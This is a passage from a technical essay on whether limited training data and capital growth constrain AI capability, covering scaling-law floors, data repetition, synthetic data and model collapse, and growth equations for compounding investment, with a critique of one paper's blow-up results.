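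The correction moves the floor for 10 trillion tokens by 0.08, more than a tenfold increase in data would under either set of constants. The uncertainty also remains large, since the standard error of L∞ alone is 0.03, nearly as large as the entire 0.037 contributed by limited data at 10 trillion tokens.

A bigger worry is that the law fits worst when data is scarce relative to model size, which is when the floor matters most. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter (the optimum is about 20) because the losses in those runs were far higher than the law predicts. A laboratory that keeps enlarging its models on a fixed body of text is heading toward that range.

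In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) also found that the Chinchilla law's errors grow as model size and data get further out of balance. They correct for this by raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. This cut the average error for the largest models from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on their own training runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent on another set. Their law still has a floor when D is fixed.

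In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the case of fixed data by training models of up to 1.4 billion parameters for several passes over 100 to 400 million unique tokens. Extra data lowered the loss of large models more than that of small ones, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts equal reductions. Xu and colleagues fitted a law in which model size and data interact, and it gives a floor on loss of 0.306 + 2.249·D^(−0.125), with D in billions of tokens.

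On this estimate, ten times the data removes 25 percent of the avoidable loss, compared with 57 percent using the corrected Chinchilla constants. The exponents in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), which come from experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, give about 42 percent. The experiments all show a floor, but two of the three estimates come from datasets thousands of times smaller than 10 trillion tokens, so they are a poor guide to how high the floor is at that scale.

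### How algorithms move the floor

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. The best loss with standard methods was 3.75. More compute eventually led to overfitting, where a model memorises its training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. Too many passes through the text raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

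They then strengthened weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters small, up to 30 times its usual setting. Loss now fell steadily towards an estimated limit of 3.43 as models grew. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained large models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. They estimated that the standard methods would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match that.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) accounts for overfitting by adding a term to the scaling law that grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of distinct data rises. With data fixed, the best model has a finite size, and larger models perform worse. Loss still has a floor, but a laboratory reaches it by choosing the right model size and training for long enough.

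The term b/D^y is a floor only for a particular way of training. One way to represent better algorithms is to replace D with A_D·D, where A_D is the algorithms' data efficiency. Doubling A_D then has the same effect as doubling the data. L∞ doesn't change, so better algorithms can bring the loss closer to L∞ but never below it.

### From loss to capability

Whether a floor on loss caps capability depends on how one converts loss into capability. Jafari and colleagues propose a standard scale based on the logarithm of the loss divided by its lowest possible value. Capability is zero at a reference loss and rises as loss falls. If the reference loss is 3 and L∞ is 1.817, capability cannot exceed ln(3/1.817), or 0.50, even with infinite data. With 10 trillion tokens, the maximum is 0.48. On their scale, then, capability cannot go to infinity, and data saturation makes little difference.

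Hao and Merrill convert loss under the Chinchilla law into quality using the formula 1/(L − L∞). Quality has no maximum if both data and model size can grow, but a fixed amount of data limits it however large the model becomes. With the corrected constants, the limit is 27 for 10 trillion tokens and 63 for 100 trillion.

They also calculate that the Chinchilla law has an elasticity of substitution of about 0.76. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is 0 for strict complements and 1 when the inputs are multiplied together. As long as it stays below 1, a fixed supply of one input caps the output, however much there is of the other.

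| How data enters | What a fixed supply limits | Effect of adding compute |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the rate of improvement | The growth rate if p is 1 or less, the blow-up date if p is above 1 | Faster improvement, without limit |
| Strict complement in the rate | The same | None once data is the scarcer input |
| Strict complement in the level | The level of capability | None once data is the scarcer input |
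| Chinchilla law, with quality as 1/(L − L∞) | The level of capability | Ever smaller gains towards the cap |

For training on a fixed body of text, the evidence favours the last row. The experiments measure the level of loss directly, and they show diminishing returns to compute, which the multiplier form lacks. They do not cover everything that could count as capability, or substitutes for human text, such as synthetic data.

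The cap in that row also assumes fixed algorithms. With the corrected constants, data efficiency would have to rise by 30 percent a year to raise the cap by 10 percent a year. If AI systems find the improvements themselves, A_D becomes part of the feedback loop, and constant D no longer guarantees a constant cap. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it gets more out of each token, and that data will therefore not become a bottleneck. The 5.17-fold gain at 200 million tokens shows that large improvements were available, but it came from a single set of changes, and the cap will keep rising only if new improvements are found every year.

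## Whether usable training data is running out

The caps on capability in the last section apply only while the supply of data stays at its ceiling. Kim and colleagues cite growth rates that suggest the supply could soon reach that point. The text on the web grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute that developers use for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict general text, grows fourfold a year. How soon the ceiling matters depends on how much unused text remains and what else developers can use instead.

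### The stock of human text

In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Their research group, Epoch AI, revised the forecast in 2024. *Will we run out of data?* estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gives an 80 percent chance that developers will first use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

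The 2022 estimate was about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which added another factor of two to five. The figure of 300 trillion therefore already allows for repetition, and multiplying it by a number of passes would count that repetition twice.

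The stock of usable training data is uncertain by a factor of ten, but this moves the date it runs out by only a few years. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D for N parameters and D tokens. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this equals 0.3·D², so ten times the data supports a hundred times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows a hundredfold in 3.3 years.

The choice of model size matters about as much. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often "overtrain" them on far more than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a given stock of text supports only a hundredth of the compute that it would at 20. Epoch AI expected developers to be using all public text in 2028 with compute-optimal training, in 2027 with five times the optimal ratio and in 2025 with a hundred times. According to *Pretraining progress is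 mostly data*, an experimental study on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, leading models are now overtrained by up to a hundred times. If a hundred times is typical, the largest developers have probably already reached the limit of public text.

AI progress did not visibly stall when this happened. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that scarce text slowed progress in 2025, but that new methods such as reinforcement learning compensated for this. It does not measure either effect.

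Epoch AI's total leaves out images, video and private messages. Epoch AI judged that developers were unlikely to use private messages at scale, because of legal obstacles and because competing companies hold them.

### What another pass through the data is worth

Epoch AI's allowance for repetition rests on a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023. They replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla law with an effective number, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, restate as:

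D_rep = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. Four passes are then worth as much as 3.7U fresh tokens, 16 passes are worth 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U.

In this formula, repeating data never raises the loss, but in practice too many passes do. Kim and colleagues point out that, before fitting the formula, Muennighoff's team removed most of the runs in which this happened. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found a better fit by counting repeated tokens as fresh and adding a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes,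 and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token.

They then tested the setup each law predicts is best for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
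| Overfitting penalty, full version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to one half after roughly 2.7·(D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. That is about 5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 11 at 300, the highest ratio they tested. Overtraining therefore uses up text sooner but also makes repetition more useful. At 2,000 tokens per parameter the formula gives 17 passes, but this is far outside the tested range, so the estimate is tentative.

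For a pool of 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that loss is lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data, and that any further compute makes the model worse. Their prediction applies to a single training recipe. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent when they raised weight decay to ten times its usual strength. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay for each model size and saw no point at which larger models did worse. They got their best results by averaging many models, which takes a lot of compute to run, but they also trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit at an eighth of the size.

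*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, with equal compute, several passes over a small dataset can work better than training on more examples. The result comes from a later stage of training, where models learn from long written-out reasoning.

For pre-training, all this would delay the data limit by a few years. When compute grows fourfold a year, the data needed for compute-optimal training doubles every year, so a tenfold gain from repetition would delay the limit by 3.3 years. The 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency that Kim and colleagues found would delay it by 2.4 years.

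### Better algorithms or better data

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) looked at more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The published version gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which corresponds to a 64-fold to 1.5-fold reduction a year. The "data-augmenting" argument that Cunningham and colleagues cite is based on this work.

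The argument holds only if the gains come from methods that extract more from any text, which is hard to establish from past results. In a scaling law that contains A_D·D, the data efficiency A_D rises both when a new method extracts more from each token and when developers switch to more informative tokens. A fit to loss, model size and token counts can't separate these two causes.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) thinks the second explanation accounts for most of the gains. His main example is Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 even though their architectures and training setups are almost the same. Millidge credits larger datasets and, above all, data aimed at the skills that developers test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. He admits that he is arguing from experience without detailed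 evidence, and he suggests testing the claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers chose one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

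They describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding them together explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. Their figures for compute fit this description less well. Independent gains would multiply to a factor of 44, but the combined gain they measured was 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only a factor of 15 over six years. Either the gains from better data and better recipes partly overlap, or noise in the benchmarks distorts the comparison.

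The largest runs used 10^19 operations, billions of times fewer than the 5×10^28 that Epoch AI thought the stock of text could support. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so filtering may help them more than large ones. Small runs also don't show the benefit of methods that help only at scale, and *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the MIT FutureTech group, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training to such methods.

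Ho has since moved towards Millidge's position. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), he says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer because the measured gains include those from better data, and he accepts that data quality may explain most of them.

If so, past gains are a poor guide to how long data efficiency can keep rising. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and once a developer has picked out the best text in a fixed stock, better selection can't improve the data further. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best data that developers can readily get from human experts and their work. Progress up to that ceiling could still be fast, since AI systems could automate much of the trial and error in choosing data. Progress beyond it requires better data than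 people have produced so far.

### Training on generated text

A language model can write unlimited text, but a successor that learns only from this text may perform worse than the original. Researchers call this model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand is about a rare disease, and a model reproduces this rate perfectly. A sample of 1,000 of its sentences will still omit the disease 37 percent of the time, and a successor trained only on a sample that omits it cannot learn about the disease.

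Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, describes the process with a simple equation. If P is the distribution of human text, Q_t is that of the model in generation t, and α is the share of training data that comes from outside the model, then an ideal learner follows

Q_(t+1) = α·P + (1 − α)·Q_t

Each generation removes a fraction α of the remaining difference from human text. With α at 10 percent, nine tenths of the original difference is gone after 22 generations. If α is zero, nothing corrects the sampling errors, and they build up. This fits experiments that Zenil cites, in which models stayed stable as long as enough real data remained in the mix. He concludes that models collapse if α shrinks towards zero, and therefore that AI that improves itself with less and less outside help must degenerate.

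However, models need not collapse even if the share of real data shrinks toward zero. A simple example is a series of models that each learn one number, the average of some quantity, from batches of equal size. If each generation trains only on a new batch from its predecessor, the errors accumulate, and by generation 100 the variance of the estimate is 100 times that of the first model. If each generation also keeps all the earlier batches, the new batch in generation t shifts the estimate by only 1/t of its own error. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... times that of the first model, a multiple that never exceeds 1.65. By generation 100, the estimate is still nearly as good as the first, although real data make up only 1 percent of the total. Zenil's theorem about drift assumes that every generation adds an error of the same size, which is not true when old data stay in the training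 set.

His argument that autonomy leads to collapse is also doubtful, because he counts feedback from an environment or an external checker as outside signal, and an AI system could get plenty of both by running programs and experiments without human help.

Keeping old batches prevents damage in this example, but it never makes the estimate better than the first one. Zenil uses a theorem from information theory to show more generally that a model trained on its own output cannot gain information about the original source. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that a model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate another of the same size, reached a lower loss than its teacher. The teacher had presumably not learned everything it could from its 200 million tokens, so the student could improve on it without new information.

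Jafari and colleagues express the value of synthetic text as a single number, ρ:

D_eff = D_real + ρ·D_synth

Here ρ is the value of a synthetic token relative to a real one of equal quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer can estimate it the way Chai and Xiong valued repetition. Suppose a model trained on 10 trillion real and 20 trillion synthetic tokens does as well as one trained on 16 trillion real tokens. The synthetic tokens were worth 6 trillion real ones, so ρ is 6/20, or 0.3. With the corrected Chinchilla constants from the last section, adding the synthetic tokens removes 16 percent of the loss due to limited data.

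If ρ were constant, the ceiling on data would disappear, because enough synthetic text could replace any amount of real text. But if doubling the synthetic text to 40 trillion tokens halves ρ to 0.15, the contribution stays at 6 trillion and the ceiling remains. The ceiling therefore depends on how ρ changes as synthetic text accumulates, which cannot be determined from a single measurement. The scale is also too narrow, because material that degrades a model has a negative ρ, and problems aimed at one skill may teach that skill better than the same number of tokens from the web.

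Jafari and colleagues also claim that effective data can grow no faster than the sum of the growth rates of D_real, ρ and D_synth. In the example, if real text grows by 3 percent and synthetic text doubles while ρ stays at 0.3, the sum is 103 percent, but D_eff rises by 39 percent, from 16 to 22.3 trillion. The claim can be false when ρ falls. If real text grows by 3 percent, ρ halves and the amount of synthetic text stays the same, the sum is −47 percent, but D_eff falls by only 17 percent.

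### Where practice can produce data

Generated data can contain new information if something other than the model decides which of it is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Tests can check code, and software such as Lean can check mathematical proofs. Developers also pay for simulated workplaces, such as copies of shopping websites, in which models practise longer tasks. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at around $1 billion each in 2025, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

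Zenil accepts that his collapse result does not apply when a fixed external checker judges the output. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, could learn from its own games because the rules determined who had won.

A model can use compute to generate training data by practicing tasks, and the compute required depends on how often it succeeds. A pass-or-fail verdict provides one bit of information when success and failure are equally likely, but only about 0.01 bits when one attempt in a thousand succeeds. At that success rate, a model also needs a thousand attempts on average to produce one correct example. Millidge gives this as a reason reinforcement learning began to work for language models only recently, because earlier models succeeded too rarely to learn from their attempts.

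Models have now solved two mathematical problems for which no training set contained a human solution. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, with a Lean version. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean has checked the main result, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The results don't show how much of this ability came from practice and how much from human text, but they do show that the stock of human proofs does not limit what models can prove.

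Few other fields have a checker as good as Lean. Zenil argues that if the checker is a trained model, it can drift in the same way as the model it judges, and if it is a simple rule, the model can learn to satisfy the rule without doing the task well. Forethought notes that models have plenty of data on coding but much less on good judgement in research, and that what they learn through reinforcement learning still transfers rather poorly to other tasks. It may take years to find out whether a research programme was worth starting, and more compute does little to shorten the wait.

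Products in use supply some of the missing signal. When a user corrects an answer or throws away code, the judgement comes from outside the model. A more capable product attracts more users and so generates more records of these judgements. Jafari and colleagues account for this by letting the data supply grow with capability, a link that the S-curve leaves out. User records are less reliable than a proof checker because users can be satisfied with a wrong answer. The records also mostly cover work that people already give to AI.

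Forethought expects AI progress to keep accelerating without human examples, but with a delay. In Solomonoff's example, each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before. If AI systems had to produce all their own training examples and every round took 50 percent longer as a result, the total time for all rounds would rise from 4 years to 6, but each round would still take half as long as the one before. New techniques add a similar delay, because when an AI system has just invented a method, its successor has no textbooks or tutorials to learn it from.

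This depends on the handicap staying the same across rounds. If it doubled each round, every round would take equally long and there would be no acceleration. Forethought asserts that the handicap is roughly constant but has little evidence beyond the observation that data in many areas are already close to the human-quality ceiling, possibly without any slowdown so far. The assumption is most plausible in fields like mathematics, where Lean checks a difficult proof as reliably as an easy one. In fields where better work takes longer to judge, the handicap would probably grow.

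## What the models predict when capital compounds

Money can buy more of nearly every other input, and if the AI systems it pays for earn a return, it also brings in more money. The capital equation from the first section describes this loop:

dK/dt = r·K^ζ − δ·K

Here r sets the pace of reinvestment. In Jones's equation δ stood for researchers' productivity, but here it is the share of capital that wears out each year. Doubling the capital doubles yearly investment if ζ is 1 and multiplies it by 2.83 if ζ is 1.5.

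Suppose r is 0.2, δ is 0.1 and K starts at 1:

- For ζ = 0.5, capital levels off at 4, where replacing worn-out equipment takes up all the investment.
- For ζ = 1, capital grows at r − δ, or 10 percent a year.
- For ζ = 1.5, capital goes to infinity after 13.9 years.

In the first case capital ends up as one more fixed resource, and the results for saturating data as a multiplier apply.

The date in the last case comes from replacing K with u = K^(1−ζ), which falls to zero as K goes to infinity. The equation for u is linear, du/dt = (ζ−1)·(δ·u − r), and u reaches zero at

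T_K = −ln(1 − (δ/r)·K₀^(1−ζ)) / (δ·(ζ−1))

Without depreciation, this becomes K₀^(1−ζ)/(r·(ζ−1)), or 10 years in the example.

Capital that starts above this threshold explodes, while any smaller amount shrinks towards zero. The formula has a solution only if investment exceeds depreciation at the start, which in the example requires K₀ above 0.25. Jafari and colleagues require r > δ instead. The example meets this condition, but a starting capital of 0.16 would still shrink towards zero. Their condition also depends on the choice of units. With ζ at 1.5, measuring the same capital in units a hundred times larger makes r ten times larger and leaves δ unchanged.

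A tiny difference in starting conditions can therefore decide the outcome. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, simulated a world economy with a large population but little technology, capital or education. The economy stayed poor when those three started at 0.03107, because depreciation outpaced investment, but it exploded around 1800 when they started at 0.03117.

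### Where a capital exponent above 1 could come from

More buildings and machines do not by themselves push ζ above 1. An economy with twice as many factories and workers makes about twice as much, so it can invest about twice as much. Technology can push ζ above 1 because everyone can use the same idea at once.

Roodman works through an example in a plain-language companion piece, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and makes one unit of output per year. Over the first generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input, bringing each to two. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4 units a year. Reinvestment also quadruples, so in the next generation each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and yearly output rises to 36. One generation later,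 each input has reached 42 units and yearly output is 1,764.

In each generation, every input increases by an amount equal to its square, so ζ is 2. If growth were continuous, capital would reach infinity within a single generation. When growth happens in rounds of fixed length, capital only becomes very large. Roodman lists such time lags as one reason a real economy would not go to infinity.

Erdil and Besiroglu show that, in general, if doubling every reinvested input multiplies output by 2^d, capital follows the equation above with ζ = d. When they also allow for ideas getting harder to find, growth explodes if the returns to scale of the physical inputs, including labour, and the ratio λ/β sum to more than 1. With the economy-wide ratio of 0.32, returns to scale only have to exceed 0.68. This condition assumes that investment can produce labour, as it could if AI did the work. Korinek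 and Suh (2024) get a similar result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, which assumes a constant savings rate and no depreciation, capital accumulation sends output to infinity in finite time once machines do enough of the work in production and research.

An exponent above 1 fits long-run history rather well. Roodman fitted the same equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. He found an exponent of 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the fitted model's median date for infinite output is 2047.

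An earlier forecast of this kind failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Roodman found that the world economy has also grown more slowly since 1990 than his fitted model predicts. Neither fit is much evidence about AI companies, whose capital is a small and recent part of the world's total.

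There is also a risk of counting the same feedback twice. If ζ is above 1 because capital funds better technology, and part of that technology is AI, the capital equation already includes some of the effect that I is supposed to represent.

### Capability when capital grows exponentially

Suppose that a developer's compute is proportional to its capital. With the other resources held fixed, capability follows

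dI/dt = k·K^α·I^p

Take ζ = 1 first, so that K grows at a constant rate g. The easiest way to solve this case is to follow the percentage growth rate of capability, G = k·K^α·I^(p−1). Growth in capital raises G at the rate α·g, and growth in capability changes it at the rate (p−1)·G. Together these give

dG/dt = G·(α·g − (1−p)·G)

For p below 1, this is the logistic equation, and G settles at α·g/(1−p) from any starting value. Capability then grows exponentially. For p = 1, the last term vanishes and G grows exponentially at the rate α·g, so capability grows double-exponentially (its logarithm grows exponentially). For p above 1, G rises at least as fast as (p−1)·G², so both G and capability reach infinity in finite time.

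The table uses k = 0.5, α = 0.4 and g = 0.25 a year, with K and I both starting at 1.

| Year | Capital | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 3.03 | 3.49 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 12.2 | 25.6 | 187 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 148 | 5,390 | no finite value |
| 20 | 148 | 22,000 | 75 trillion | no finite value |

At p = 0.8, capability grows at 0.4 × 0.25/0.2, or 50 percent a year, and reaches 148 after ten years. With fixed capital, its growth would slow and it would reach 32 in the same time.

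The long-run rate is Jones's formula, λ·n/β, with capital in place of researchers and α/(1−p) in place of λ/β. Besides the estimate of 0.32 for this ratio, Erdil and Besiroglu cite meta-analyses of research productivity that imply a ratio of 1. If AI resembled the rest of the economy, 25 percent annual growth in capital would therefore produce 8 to 25 percent annual growth in capability.

Slow construction lowers these rates without changing the type of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu model the delay by making actual investment a moving average of past savings. If capital would grow by 25 percent a year with no delay or depreciation, an average delay of four years cuts this to 15.5 percent. Long-run capability growth in the p = 0.8 column then falls from 50 to 31 percent.

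In the p = 1 column, compounding capital produces the kind of growth that Ord describes, which outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. With the numbers in the table, the equation is dI/dt = I·(0.5 + 0.1·log I), which is close to his I·log I. This case requires p to be exactly 1, which may make it seem unlikely. Ord replies that this kind of objection assumes a power law. If the true law is unknown, a form such as I·log I could have a real chance of being right.

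Exponential growth in capital leaves the threshold for a blow-up at p = 1, but it makes the blow-up happen much sooner when p is only slightly above 1. At p = 1.2, the blow-up comes at year 6.9, compared with year 10 when capital is fixed. At p = 1.01, it comes at year 30 instead of year 200.

### When capital itself reaches infinity

Jafari and colleagues assume in their case study that ζ is above 1, so capital goes to infinity at T_K. Their result A1 is that if p is above 1, capability also goes to infinity, no later than T_K. Their result A2 is that if p is at most 1, capability may grow faster than any exponential but stays finite.

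The earlier example with φ(t) = 1/(1−t) contradicts A2, because capital can grow this way. If dK/dt = K² and K starts at 1, then K = 1/(1−t), which becomes infinite at T_K = 1. With k, α and p all equal to 1, capability is I₀/(1−t), so it becomes infinite at the same time even though p is not above 1.

The error is in how the paper uses the Osgood condition. The paper argues that when p is at most 1, the lower bound on growth cannot force a blow-up, but one could still occur. The paper's theorem that excludes a blow-up requires the multiplier of I^p to stay bounded over any finite period, and here the multiplier is K^α, which goes to infinity.

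One claim in the case study, that K^α has an infinite integral up to T_K, implies the opposite of A2. If the claim held, dividing the growth equation by I^p and integrating, as in the proof about resource envelopes, would show that the integral of I^(-p) with respect to I is infinite by T_K. Capability would then have to blow up for every value of p, even p = 0, where capability has no effect on its own growth.

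That claim about the integral is not always true, however. One can check it by adding up over levels of capital instead of over time. Near T_K depreciation hardly matters, and capital takes a time of dK/(r·K^ζ) to rise by a small amount dK. The integral of K^α over time therefore equals the integral of K^(α−ζ)/r over capital, from K₀ to infinity. It is infinite only if α is at least ζ − 1. Otherwise capital passes through its highest levels so quickly that they add only a finite amount, and without depreciation the total is

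K₀^(α+1−ζ) / (r·(ζ−1−α))

With ζ = 2, α = 1/2 and r = K₀ = 1, the total is 2. At p = 1, capability therefore grows by a factor of e², or about 7.39, by the time capital becomes infinite. At p = 2, capability needs a total of 1/I₀ to grow from I₀ to infinity, so it becomes infinite by T_K only if I₀ is at least 1/2. The table compares both results with exact solutions for dK/dt = K².

| α | p | I₀ | Published result | Exact solution |
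|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | finite (A2) | infinite at t = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | finite (A2) | infinite at t = 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | finite (A2) | 7.39 at t = 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | infinite by t = 1 (A1) | infinite at t = 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | infinite by t = 1 (A1) | 1/2 at t = 1 |

Both results therefore need a further condition. If α is at least ζ − 1, capability becomes infinite by T_K for any p. If α is smaller, capability stays finite up to T_K when p is at most 1, as in A2, and A1 holds only when capability starts high enough. With Roodman's exponent of 1.55 for the world economy, the threshold is α = 0.55, above the 0.4 used in the last example.

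These predictions assume that compute keeps pace with capital. In the case study, capital pays for additions to compute, roughly dC/dt = K, and Jafari and colleagues infer that compute eventually exceeds a fixed fraction of capital, less a constant. This inference holds for exponential capital but fails close to T_K, because there is too little time left to add compute. If capital is 1/(1−t) and compute starts at zero, at t = 0.999 capital is 1,000 but compute is only 6.9. Compute grows so slowly that capability at α = p = 1 reaches only 2.72 times its starting level.

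A2 is still false with this delay. If capital starts at 1 and follows dK/dt = 2·K^1.5, then K = 1/(1−t)². If compute also starts at 1, then dC/dt = K gives C = 1/(1−t), and with α = p = 1 capability is again I₀/(1−t). The delay raises the α needed for a blow-up from ζ − 1 to (ζ−1)/(2−ζ) when ζ is below 2.

### Whether costs and borrowing limits keep capital exponential

No company can own infinite capital, so an exponent above 1 cannot last. In Theorem 4, Jafari and colleagues give economic reasons why capital should grow no faster than exponentially.

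Suppliers charge more when orders rise. Suppose the price of a unit of compute is 1 + Q when developers order Q units a year. Doubling orders from 1 to 2 raises the price from 2 to 3 and the total bill from 2 to 6. Fast construction also costs more per unit than slow construction, and economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. Under the theorem, a 1 percent rise in capital raises compute by at most 1 percent in the long run.

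The remaining reason is a limit on finance. Lenders and investors provide at most a fixed fraction m of existing capital each year, and a share κ of what they provide goes on the cost of raising it. If Π(K) is the largest profit that capital K can earn and s is the share of profit that the company reinvests, then

dK/dt ≤ s·Π(K) + m·(1−κ)·K − δ·K

Each extra unit of capital adds less profit than the last, so the curve Π(K) lies below some straight line, and the right-hand side of the capital equation grows at most in proportion to K. If profit is at most 20 percent of capital and the company reinvests half of it, then with m = 0.3, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, capital grows by at most 0.10 + 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.17, or 17 percent a year.

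If this bound holds, ζ cannot stay above 1, and the theorem rules out the situation described in Results A1 and A2. Capability then grows no faster than the exponential-capital table shows, and the threshold returns to p = 1.

The theorem's test for a blow-up gives a different answer because it adds elasticities with respect to capital instead of capability. For the p = 0.8 column, the sum is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, which indicates a possible blow-up, but growth there is an ordinary exponential. Compute in that column rises by only 0.5% for each 1% increase in capability, so the correct sum is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.

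The profit term has a more serious gap. Π(K) flattens out when capability is held fixed, but in Jafari and colleagues' model output also rises with capability. If better AI raises the profit on the same capital from 20 to 40 percent, the limit on growth in the example rises from 17 to 27 percent a year. Further improvement raises it again, so no single exponential bounds capital for all time. The borrowing limit does not close the gap because it applies only to outside money.

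*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which production generates data and the data makes capital more productive. Accumulating data with capital fixed produces only finite growth, as does accumulating capital with productivity fixed. When both accumulate, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if the returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) describes an earlier model with the same property, in which factors of production become infinite jointly though none would do so alone.

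Farboodi and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simple economy in which output is Y = A·K, where A is the productivity of capital, and households save a fixed share s. If A is constant, capital grows exponentially, as Theorem 4 says it should. Now suppose that A rises with output as Y^ω, where ω lies between 0 and 1. Then Y = K^(1/(1−ω)), and capital follows

dK/dt = s·K^(1/(1−ω)) − δ·K

This is the capital equation with ζ = 1/(1−ω), which is above 1 for any positive ω. Even with ω = 0.1, ζ is 1.11. If s = 0.2 and there is no depreciation, capital that starts at 1 then reaches infinity after 45 years.

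Theorem 4 would rule this out only if profit per unit of capital had a limit that held however capable AI became. Rising supply prices could impose such a limit if they absorbed the extra profit as fast as better AI created it. Whether they would depends on how strongly AI earnings respond to capability.

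## When AI earnings pay for more AI

A company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips and data, which improve its AI further. The strength of this loop depends on how much earnings rise for each percent of extra capability. Cunningham and colleagues build on the theory of Davidson and colleagues, combining that elasticity with the feedback from AI research in one condition for self-sustaining acceleration. To use the total exponent of Jafari and colleagues, a modeller must already know how compute and data respond to capability, whereas Cunningham and colleagues derive that response from earnings.

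### The three-loop condition

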